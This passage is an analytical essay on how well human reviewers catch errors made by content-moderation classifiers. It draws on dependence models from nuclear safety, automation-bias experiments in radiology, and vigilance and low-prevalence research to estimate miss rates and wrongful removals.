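miss rate = m(1 − u) + m × u × r + (1 − m)r

The first term covers misses that nobody reports, the second covers reported misses that a reviewer clears, and the third is unchanged. With m and r at 10% and u at 30%, the terms are 7%, 0.3% and 9%, for a total of 16.3%. In the year of 1,000 harmful conversations, users would report 30 of the classifier's 100 misses, and reviewers would stop 27 of those 30.

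If users reported every miss, the rate would fall to 10%, which is the reviewers' own error rate. The formula assumes that reports arrive before the harm is done. It also leaves out any benefit from reporting an item that a reviewer has already cleared, although such a report might prompt a second look.

The assumption that reviewers do equally well on reported items is probably too generous. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second catches a smaller share of the cases the first missed than it would if they were independent. The conversations a classifier misses may be ambiguous or coded, and reviewers may well find them harder too. If reviewers cleared 30% of the reported misses instead of 10%, the overall rate would be 16.9%.

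*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a check on payments from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, before the state pays out, and compares review with and without a second route. An AI system flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a case file, and reviewers correct 80% of those flagged. The system therefore misses 20% of the visible errors and reviewers fail to correct another 16%, which leaves 36% uncorrected. The system cannot flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never disclosed, so m is 100% for those errors.

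From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start at or above that level, and review of AI flags alone brings 19 of them below it. In the combined design, reviewers check all the flags and then search unflagged cases in the order given by a separate statistical risk model. This brings all but Washington, D.C., below the threshold. D.C. remains an exception partly because reviewers in this design never search a flagged case for other errors. The detection and correction rates are assumptions rather than measurements, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact figures, since errors without a visible trace can be found only by looking at unflagged cases.

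### Why wrong flags multiply

A wrong flag leads to a wrongful ban or removal only if a reviewer upholds it. Let f be the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and w the chance that a reviewer upholds a wrong flag:

rate of wrongful action = f × w

If a platform receives 10 million harmless posts and the classifier flags 1% of them, reviewers get 100,000 wrong flags. If they uphold 5% of those, the platform wrongly removes 5,000 posts, or 0.05% of the total. A wrongful removal occurs only if both checks fail, as a bow-tie diagram requires for two barriers in a row. The classifier and reviewer can therefore be nearly two barriers against wrongful removals but only one against missed threats, because reviewers don't see the threats the classifier fails to flag.

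The difference arises because the platform acts only when both checks agree. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, call this an AND rule and show that it gives fewer false positives but also catches fewer real cases. An OR rule, under which either check is enough, does the opposite. It would give the 1% miss rate of two full checks, but if the classifier and the reviewer each wrongly judged 1% of harmless posts to be harmful, independently of each other, the platform would remove 199,000 of the 10 million.

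The OR rule would also require people to read nearly every item. Suppose 0.3% of 10 million items are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Reviewers who see only flagged items would read about 127,000. Large services accept the higher miss rate to reduce the number of items people must read.

Multiplying f by w is safe only if w was measured on harmless posts that the classifier flagged. The classifier flags harmless posts that resemble harmful ones, and people may find those difficult too. In the hate speech study, even trained annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful. If an operator tests its reviewers on ordinary harmless posts and finds that they condemn 5%, using that figure for w could underestimate how often both checks fail.

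Multiplying the failure rates of two checks can greatly underestimate how often both fail, as medical data from Fanshawe and colleagues show. Their data include 1,299 patients in Oxford who had symptoms but no bowel cancer, and who took the same stool test twice. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of them. If the second had been independent of the first, about 11 of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did. Human review is not a repeat of the classifier's test, but it has much in common with one when the reviewer applies the same policy to the same text.

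### THERP's five levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers often use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from a 1983 handbook, to estimate how one error affects the next. The analyst starts with k, the probability that a person would fail at a task if nothing had gone wrong before it. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, and a formula gives the probability that the person fails after an earlier failure.

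In moderation, k would be the probability that a reviewer who hasn't seen the classifier's output judges a harmless item to be harmful, and the earlier failure would be the classifier wrongly flagging that item. The table's k of 5% is only an illustration. Experiments that give reviewers incorrect machine judgements provide measured rates.

| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the reviewer upholds a wrong flag | Wrongful removals per 100,000 wrong flags |
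|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 5,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 9.75% | 9,750 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 18.6% | about 18,600 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 52.5% | 52,500 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100,000 |

Better reviewers help much less when the two checks' failures are dependent. If training cut k from 5% to 0.1%, wrongful removals would fall by a factor of 50 at zero dependence, but only from 52.5% to about 50% of wrong flags at high dependence.

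Choosing the level of dependence is the hard part. SPAR-H, a later method that borrows THERP's formulas, bases it on whether the same crew did both tasks, close together in time, in the same place and without additional cues. Those criteria suggest little dependence when a reviewer works in another office several hours after the flag. Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, warn against applying such criteria rigidly. Their longer list of mechanisms includes a shared mindset, misleading feedback from equipment, and a second checker who is not truly independent. Any of these could make a reviewer's errors depend on a classifier's, even hours or months later.

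According to *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), dependence breaks when new information changes a person's understanding of the situation. In the paper's example, operators at a nuclear plant disbelieve instruments that show the coolant level falling. When the level drops far enough, pumps start to malfunction and alarms sound. Whaley and Kelly judge that this would force the operators to think again, so they assign zero dependence to the next action. A user's earlier conversations might also change a reviewer's understanding, for instance by showing that an alarming message came from a novel the user was writing. The classifier's score could not do this, because it only repeats the judgement that the reviewer needs to check.

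There are good reasons not to treat the table as a measurement. It was designed for successive human actions at the level of pressing buttons and turning switches. Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the five levels came "without a documented technical basis". The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

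Using THERP for a machine followed by a person is an analogy. It has some support, since Whaley and Kelly allow the first event to be a hardware failure. But a classifier has no mindset for the reviewer to share, and it can influence the reviewer only through what the screen shows, which is a flag and perhaps a score or a highlighted passage. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model in 2021 that may be easier to adapt, because it traces how a first failure changes the context in which people act afterwards.

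THERP also has no level for negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, want to close this gap. Negative dependence is quite possible in moderation. Reviewers who have cleared a hundred wrong flags in a morning may become suspicious of every flag and uphold fewer wrong ones than they would unaided. The same suspicion could also lead them to dismiss correct flags, which would raise r.

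### Estimating dependence from counts

Yang and Park replace the five levels with a single scale. They write the degree of dependence as a percentage, a, so that

P(second failure | first failure) = [a + (100 − a)k] / 100

We can picture this as the reviewer going along with the flag a fraction *a* of the time and otherwise judging as if unaided. Setting *a* to 5%, 14.3% or 50% gives THERP's low, moderate and high levels of dependence.

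They then solve the equation for a, so that an analyst can calculate it from observed failures. Let N be the number of wrong flags that reviewers judged, and B the number that they upheld:

a = 100 × (B − Nk) / [N(1 − k)]

The numerator is the number of errors beyond what unaided reviewers would have made. The denominator is the largest that number could be.

Suppose reviewers judged 200 wrong flags and upheld 80, and an operator expects them to err 5% of the time unaided. Unaided, they would have misjudged 10 of the 200, so there are 70 extra errors out of a possible 190. This gives a degree of dependence of about 37%, between THERP's moderate and high levels. With only 200 flags, random variation alone means the estimate could range from roughly 30% to 44%.

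The result depends even more on k. If reviewers would have condemned 30% of these items without any flag, because the items look like real threats, the expected number is 60. The extra errors fall to 20 out of 140, and a falls to 14.3%. If k were 40%, a would be zero, and the flags would have had no measurable influence. An estimate of k should therefore come from blind review of the same wrongly flagged items, in which reviewers don't see the flag or score. In practice, getting these counts requires an audit.

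Yang and Park had a similar difficulty. Their data came from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and they could not observe how often the students would fail at a task uninfluenced by earlier ones, so they took a k of 0.1% from SPAR-H. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions, each based on 12 to 16 trials, ranged from about 20% to 100%. One of the two estimates of 100% rests on a single trial in which both actions failed. The formula is algebraically sound, but this first use of it gives little evidence about the right numbers for nuclear operators and none about moderators.

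They also set any negative estimate of a to zero. For moderation, an analyst would do better to report the negative value, since it may be a sign that reviewers have stopped trusting the classifier.

### Routing and shared blind spots

When reviewers see only the conversations a classifier flags, they can't act on one it misses. This is dependence through routing, and in THERP's terms it is complete. Better training or blind review won't change it, because even a skilled reviewer who knows nothing about the classifier never sees the missed conversation.

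With shared blind spots, both checks may examine an item separately and still fail because the same feature misleads them. Strigini and colleagues express this with a covariance, which measures how far two checks find the same cases difficult. If a machine and a person each look at every case, then

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

Suppose 90% of harmful conversations are in plain language and 10% are in coded language. The classifier and a reviewer who sees everything each miss 5% of the plain conversations and 55% of the coded ones, or 10% overall. On any single conversation, neither check's result affects the other's. Both miss 0.25% of the plain conversations and about 30% of the coded ones, or 3.25% overall. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1%, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance.

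The covariance can also be negative. A classifier that was especially good at coded language would help this reviewer more than you would expect from its average miss rate. Similarly, Strigini and colleagues argue that software that detects the cancers readers find hard to see could be very useful even if it did much worse on most other cases.

Blind spots also make user reports less effective as a second route to human review. In this example, more than half of the conversations that the classifier misses are in code, so reviewers would clear about a third of the ones that users report, rather than a tenth. If users report 30% of the misses, the overall miss rate falls by 2 percentage points instead of the 2.7 a platform might expect.

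A policy text is a likely source of shared blind spots. A company may give the same definition of a violent threat to the people who label the classifier's training data and to the reviewers. If the definition leaves out threats phrased as jokes, the classifier learns to score them low, and reviewers dismiss the ones that users report. Both checks can also fail on acceptable posts. If a rule against slurs has no exception for quotation, the classifier will learn to flag a victim who repeats a slur to complain about it, and a conscientious reviewer will uphold the flag.

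In Chohlas-Wood's proposed system, the caseworker and the language model could also fail for the same reason. The model would check each benefit calculation against the written instructions that caseworkers use. If those instructions described a deduction wrongly, a caseworker who followed them would make an error, and the model would not flag it.

Blind review does not remove this dependence, because reviewers who never see the score still work from the same text. An operator will not notice it by checking decisions against the policy either, because the classifier and the reviewer have both applied the policy correctly. To find it, someone has to judge a sample of items by a different standard, such as whether the threat was real or whether the family received the right amount.

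## Experiments in which reviewers see a wrong machine judgement

Researchers can measure how often people err after a machine has erred. They ask people to judge images or texts and show them a machine's supposed conclusions, some of which are deliberately wrong. People who do much worse on the items with wrong conclusions show automation bias.

Most of these experiments come from medicine, especially radiology, where software that marks suspicious areas on scans dates back to the 1980s.

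### Acting on a wrong flag and overlooking what has none

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, errors of commission and errors of omission (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*). A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong flag, for instance by banning a user over a violent scene from the user's novel. More errors of commission mean a higher w, the chance that a reviewer upholds a wrong flag.

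A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking something the machine didn't mark. This can happen within a flagged conversation, if the classifier highlights a joke about a fight and the reviewer misses a real plan forty messages later. It can also happen when a user reports a conversation and the screen shows a reassuringly low score from the classifier.

Much of the evidence on omission concerns computer-aided detection (CAD), the forerunner of today's AI tools for reading scans. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) summarize this research in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. In one study, radiologists using CAD on mammograms were more likely to miss a finding if the software had missed it too. In another, CAD helped radiologists detect easier cancers but made them worse at detecting difficult ones, apparently because they relied on the software most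 when they were unsure.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

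The 11 least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the 11 with moderate experience fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Even among the five most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the suggested category was too high, the closest equivalent to a wrong flag, the least experienced group followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

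The drops are large, but the radiologists never read the images unaided, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged anyway.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without it. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. It had made these mistakes in routine use, so they are more realistic than invented ones.

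The three trainees rated the wrongly marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with 9 without it. The number of such ratings fell from 18 to 14 among three board-certified radiologists, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 among three specialist neuroradiologists. With only three readers in each group, one unusually sceptical specialist could have changed the result.

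The software also helped the trainees, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Many readers trusted that its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. The experiment couldn't show whether this trust would lead to errors of omission, because Kim and colleagues had chosen the scans based on what the software had marked.

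Experience made an even bigger difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, read 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong. The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. The ten advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

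When the machine's estimate was wrong, early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases fell from 92% to 48%. These cases correspond to harmful items that a classifier scores low. A reviewer who sees a low score alongside a user's report might make the same mistake.

The experiment's conditions may have helped the advanced residents succeed. The cases were written reports, so nobody had to interpret an image, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Errors that large are probably easier to notice than a classifier's typical mistakes. The residents also had to rate their confidence in each estimate, which may have encouraged them to question it.

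### Dependence in these experiments

Yang and Park's formula for the degree of dependence, *a*, makes it possible to compare these results. In terms of accuracy, it becomes

a = 1 − (accuracy with a wrong machine judgement / accuracy unaided)

If a study has no unaided readings, reviewers' accuracy when shown a correct machine judgement has to be used instead. This probably makes *a* too high, because the correct judgements helped the reviewers.

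| Readers | Baseline | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: least experienced | Correct suggestion | 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | Correct suggestion | 69% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: most experienced | Correct suggestion | 45% |
| Kim and colleagues: trainees | Same scans, unaided | 63% |
| Kim and colleagues: board-certified radiologists | Same scans, unaided | 22% |
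| Kim and colleagues: neuroradiologists | Same scans, unaided | 0% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | Correct estimate | 41% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | Correct estimate | 2% |

In the rows for the aneurysm study, any rating other than "certainly not present" counts as an error, so the errors include cases where readers only became less sure. THERP's "high" level of dependence is 50%, and the three least experienced groups fall on both sides of it. These results don't support a single figure for human review, because assuming zero dependence would be about right for the neuroradiologists but badly wrong for the trainees.

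Experience doesn't always protect reviewers from wrong suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms and judge each breast separately, and 8 of the 30 machine suggestions were wrong. Accuracy was 78% when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong, a relative drop of about 64%. Radiologists who regularly read mammograms made about as many errors as those who rarely did.

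These experiments don't show that machine assistance makes doctors worse overall. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies than the evidence of benefit. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A good classifier can improve the average result even if reviewers accept most of its mistakes. But the average is of little help to someone investigating a failure, who wants to know whether the reviewer had a real chance of correcting the classifier if it was wrong in that case.

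### Experiments with online content

Researchers have done far less of this work on content moderation. The recent experiment closest to a reviewer's job is in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026). In it, 232 people recruited online each judged 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot as toxic or not toxic. Participants always saw how one group of earlier annotators had labelled the conversation. For some conversations, they also saw the prediction of a model trained on the task. The right answer was the majority view of a larger and more varied pool of annotators.

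Participants were right 49.8% of the time without the model's prediction and 48.2% with it. The prediction contained useful information, but they evidently didn't benefit from it. It looks more like they ignored the model than deferred to it, but the figures combine right and wrong predictions, so some participants may have followed wrong predictions while others ignored correct ones.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that machine suggestions influenced reviewers much more strongly. They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, which in the main experiment were about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people read each excerpt and chose from a list of themes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When people saw those labels, this rose to between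 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. All five agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

People who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they were no faster. Because the themes are open to interpretation, it isn't clear how much of the shift was error. Some people may have noticed a theme they would otherwise have missed. Either way, five reviewers who have all seen the same label no longer give five independent opinions. The same problem arises when a platform sends a flagged post to three people and shows each of them the score.

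The shift also made the model look more accurate. On a standard measure of accuracy, Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 0.47 out of 1 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that tests its classifier against decisions by reviewers who saw the classifier's flags will overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied moderation more directly, using disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Fifty people each judged 70 disputes, half of them with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Without suggestions, they favoured merchants for poor reasons. For example, when one side's statement mentioned compensation, the share supporting the merchant rose by 15.5 percentage points. The suggestions reduced or removed most of these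 biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. However, Li and colleagues based the suggestions on the judgements of experienced crowd moderators and made sure they were good, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a classifier is wrong.

### What carries over from medicine

There are so few moderation experiments that an investigator has to rely partly on radiology. The basic finding, that people follow wrong suggestions, probably carries over to moderation, since it appeared with several kinds of scan and with written cases. The size of the effect may differ, for four reasons.

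Radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues spent an average of 1.3 minutes on each mammogram, and were more accurate when they took longer than average. A moderator who reviews 100 tweets an hour has 36 seconds for each. That may leave less time to form an opinion separate from the classifier's, though a tweet also takes less time to read than a mammogram.

The stakes affect which mistakes people would rather make. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was real. Reviewers of possible threats may feel similar pressure, since dismissing a correct flag could lead to deaths. Spam reviewers probably don't, so they may find it easier to overrule a flag.

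Radiologists and moderators also differ in training. Many radiologists learned to read images without AI, so they can judge an image unaided. A moderator who has only worked from flags might be more like a first-year resident than a specialist, though moderators judge language, which they have used all their lives.

Finally, medical judgements can usually be checked against a correct answer, though less often than one might expect. Kim and colleagues had a definitive test for only one of their 20 scans and otherwise relied on two senior specialists, who agreed on every case. People agree much less about whether a post is hateful. A reviewer who adopts the classifier's mistaken view of an ambiguous post may never find out that it was wrong, so experience may do less to correct automation bias in moderation than in medicine.

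### People who distrust the machine

Some people rely on machines too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's decisions and prefer a human's. People become more averse after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, even if it does better than people overall.

In one experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the correct ones, but were more accurate overall.

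The design rewarded scepticism, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. In a queue where 98% of flags are right, the same scepticism could do more harm than good, because reviewers might clear more of the harmful items.

When the radiologists studied by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues disagreed with a machine's suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, so disagreement isn't proof of good judgement. An operator that cites frequent overrulings as evidence of independent review would also have to show that the overrulings were usually right.

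Small features of the task can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. Beck and colleagues required half the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Many review tools could similarly discourage reviewers from rejecting a machine's judgement, for instance by asking for a written reason only when they dismiss a flag.

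The kind of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke the rules on what to count. If moderation is similar, reviewers will easily notice when a classifier flags a cake recipe but will often miss it when the classifier misapplies an exception in the hate speech policy.

### Explanations and judging first

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether explanations make radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. They gave some radiologists a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image supposedly led to the suggestion. They gave others the heatmap and a chart of the features that had counted for or against cancer. Neither group made significantly fewer errors than radiologists who saw only the suggestion. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two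 seconds in only 9%, so the experiment was a weak test of the chart.

Separate groups of radiologists watched videos about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. The videos made no significant difference. Sánchez describes a trial in which even physicians trained in AI literacy followed a model's wrong advice.

Heatmaps can make reviewers less accurate. Rainey and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. On X-rays that showed an injury or disease, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Showing the confidence level, one of the remedies that Dratsch suggests in the RSNA press release, doesn't help reviewers catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, such as a wrong diagnosis in Rainey and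 colleagues' study that had a confidence of 99.3%.

Guo and colleagues had more success with a language model trained to point out features of a conversation that the earlier annotators' label had not taken into account. With this help, participants' accuracy rose to 60.9%. Unlike an explanation, which usually supports the judgement that a reviewer is supposed to check, it drew attention to what that judgement had left out. This is only one experiment, and 60.9% is still poor, but it is the best evidence in this section that on-screen information can make a second judgement more useful.

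Another remedy is to have people judge before they see the machine's output, as Rainey and colleagues did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell only from 62.3% before any AI feedback to 57.5% after all of it, a relative drop of about 8%. Accuracy fell more among students than among qualified radiographers, and students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%).

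The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the result cannot be credited to the order alone. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and participants' trust in it fell during the study, which may have made it easier to ignore. Participants also viewed the X-rays on their own devices, often phones, and were right only about half the time before any feedback. The earlier CAD research does support judging first, however, because it found that poor software did more damage when its marks were visible from the start than when they appeared after the radiologist's own reading.

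Before seeing any feedback, participants in Rainey and colleagues' study were right more often on the X-rays that the AI misread (62.3%) than on those it read correctly (49.2%). If that pattern is real, the people and the AI tended to fail on different images, and showing people the AI's answer reduces the value of a second check. The AI misread only nine examinations, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

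Reviewers take longer when they judge an item before seeing the machine's output. When Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the software's marks before the scan, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A platform that hid its scores until reviewers had decided might lose a similar time saving. Hiding the scores also would not entirely hide the classifier's output, because reviewers who handle only flagged items know that each one was flagged.

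### What laboratory studies cannot show

The experimenters chose how often the machine was wrong. It was wrong in 30% of cases in the main part of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 43% in Rainey and colleagues' study and about half in the study with residents. These rates affect the results because people adjust their trust to what they see. A moderation queue may contain mostly correct flags or mostly wrong ones, and reviewers will learn different habits in each case. When harmful items are rare, wrong flags can easily outnumber correct ones. Rarity also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for, especially after hours on the task.

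Researchers also invented many of the machine errors in these experiments. When they pair a clear image with a wrong suggestion, they measure only the suggestion's influence and miss any blind spots that people share with a real classifier. In practice, the classifier and the reviewer could therefore both be wrong about the same case more often than these experiments imply, even if reviewers defer to the machine less.

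Participants know they are in a study. Some may take more care than usual, and others may take less because no patient or user will suffer. They also have little time to learn how a system behaves. Reviewers who work with one classifier for months may discover where it fails, and staff in some workplaces have resisted faulty scores. Long use could also weaken reviewers' skills. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI did cause it, testing reviewers' unaided accuracy at hiring would become a less reliable guide to their skill the longer they worked with the classifier.

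## Experiments on attention and rare targets

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. A clock hand moved in regular steps over a plain white background, and observers watched for the rare times it jumped two steps at once. During a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

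Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but that urging people to concentrate had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

The curve describes groups, and individuals often don't follow it. An investigator therefore can't assume that a reviewer who dismissed a threat in the third hour did so because of the time spent reviewing.

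### What declines

Signal detection theory, the usual framework for these experiments, separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report a target. If a reviewer's sensitivity falls, they will dismiss more correct flags and uphold more wrong ones, which raises both r and w. If their criterion becomes stricter, they will also dismiss more correct flags but will uphold fewer wrong ones.

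Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers' sensitivity to targets or their strictness about reporting them changes during a long watch. According to Klein and Feltmate, John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and found that observers consistently became stricter. Their sensitivity often didn't fall, and when it did, the drop was around 20%. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. On average, the fall was about seven tenths as large as the random variation in the scores (an effect size of 0.71).

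Thomson and colleagues later argued that such falls in sensitivity can be an illusion. In an easy task, observers raise almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion for reporting a target can only reduce their correct detections, which appears as a loss of sensitivity in the standard formulas. Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to these words and to the real targets, only the criterion had changed. Klein and Feltmate think this argument does not justify dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity, but the growing reluctance to report a target is the firmer finding.

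There are several explanations for the decrement. According to overload theories, watching for something hard to see uses up limited mental resources, and some experiments find steeper declines in harder tasks. According to underload theories, performance declines because monotony lets the mind wander. People have sometimes done better with a second task to keep them busy, which is hard to reconcile with overload theories. Hemmerich and colleagues mention an experiment in which performance declined at both low and high mental load but not at moderate load, though other experiments haven't always reproduced this.

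A third explanation is that observers start out expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported it. All three explanations could be true, but the third matters most here because a reviewer's expectations about flagged items depend on what the classifier flags.

### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

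Professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer* describes how Karla Evans and colleagues inserted 100 mammography cases, half of them with confirmed cancer, into radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same cases in one sitting, they missed 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

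Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Observers were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardised effect of 1.80, but their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly because some weak results weren't published, so the true average is probably somewhat lower. The shift grew with the difference in prevalence, which suggests a gradual adjustment rather than a special problem that begins once targets become very rare.

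### How a classifier sets queue prevalence

Queue prevalence is the share of items in the review queue that are actually harmful. Medicine has a close parallel. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that disease is much more common among cases referred to a radiologist after an initial screening than in the screened population.

Let b be the share of all incoming items that are harmful. As before, m is the classifier's miss rate and f is the share of harmless items that it flags. Then

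queue prevalence = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose one item in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones. Out of a million items, 900 harmful ones enter the review queue. If the classifier also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless items, 9,990 of those enter too, and about 8% of the queue is harmful. If it flags only 0.01% of them, about 100 enter, and about 90% of the queue is harmful. The classifier misses 100 harmful items in both cases.

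Queues for very rare threats can contain a far smaller share of harmful conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, less than 1% of the conversations in the queue will be harmful.

### Which error each queue encourages

We can use signal detection theory to estimate how a reviewer might respond to these queues. Suppose that when half the items are harmful, a reviewer misses 16% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones (a sensitivity, or d′, of 2). Suppose also that the reviewer learns how common harmful items are and sets the threshold for flagging items that minimizes total errors. Assuming, as is usual, that the evidence is normally distributed, the results are as follows:

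| Classifier's wrong-flag rate | Queue per million items | Share of queue harmful | Harmful items dismissed | Wrong flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 58% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 17% | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 54% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. In the first queue, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by eleven to one, so a sceptical reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall but dismisses about 520 of the 900 real threats. Together with the 100 that the classifier missed, 62% of all harmful items get through. With the 90% queue, only about 12% get through, but more than half of the wrong flags lead to action against someone who did nothing wrong.

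Real reviewers probably don't shift this far. They may know that a missed threat could lead to deaths, whereas the reviewer in the model treats all errors as equally bad. A classifier with few wrong flags has presumably removed the easy ones, so the remaining wrong flags may be harder to judge than those in the model. I trust the direction of the first two rows much more than the sizes.

There is less evidence about the 90% queue, because nearly all the experiments compare rare targets with a 50% baseline and few test higher rates. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, high prevalence moves the starting point of a judgement towards "target", which would make reviewers more likely to uphold wrong flags. But in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, frequent targets did not lead to more false alarms, although rare targets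 led to more misses. Automation bias is a separate reason to expect reviewers to uphold wrong flags when the classifier is usually right.

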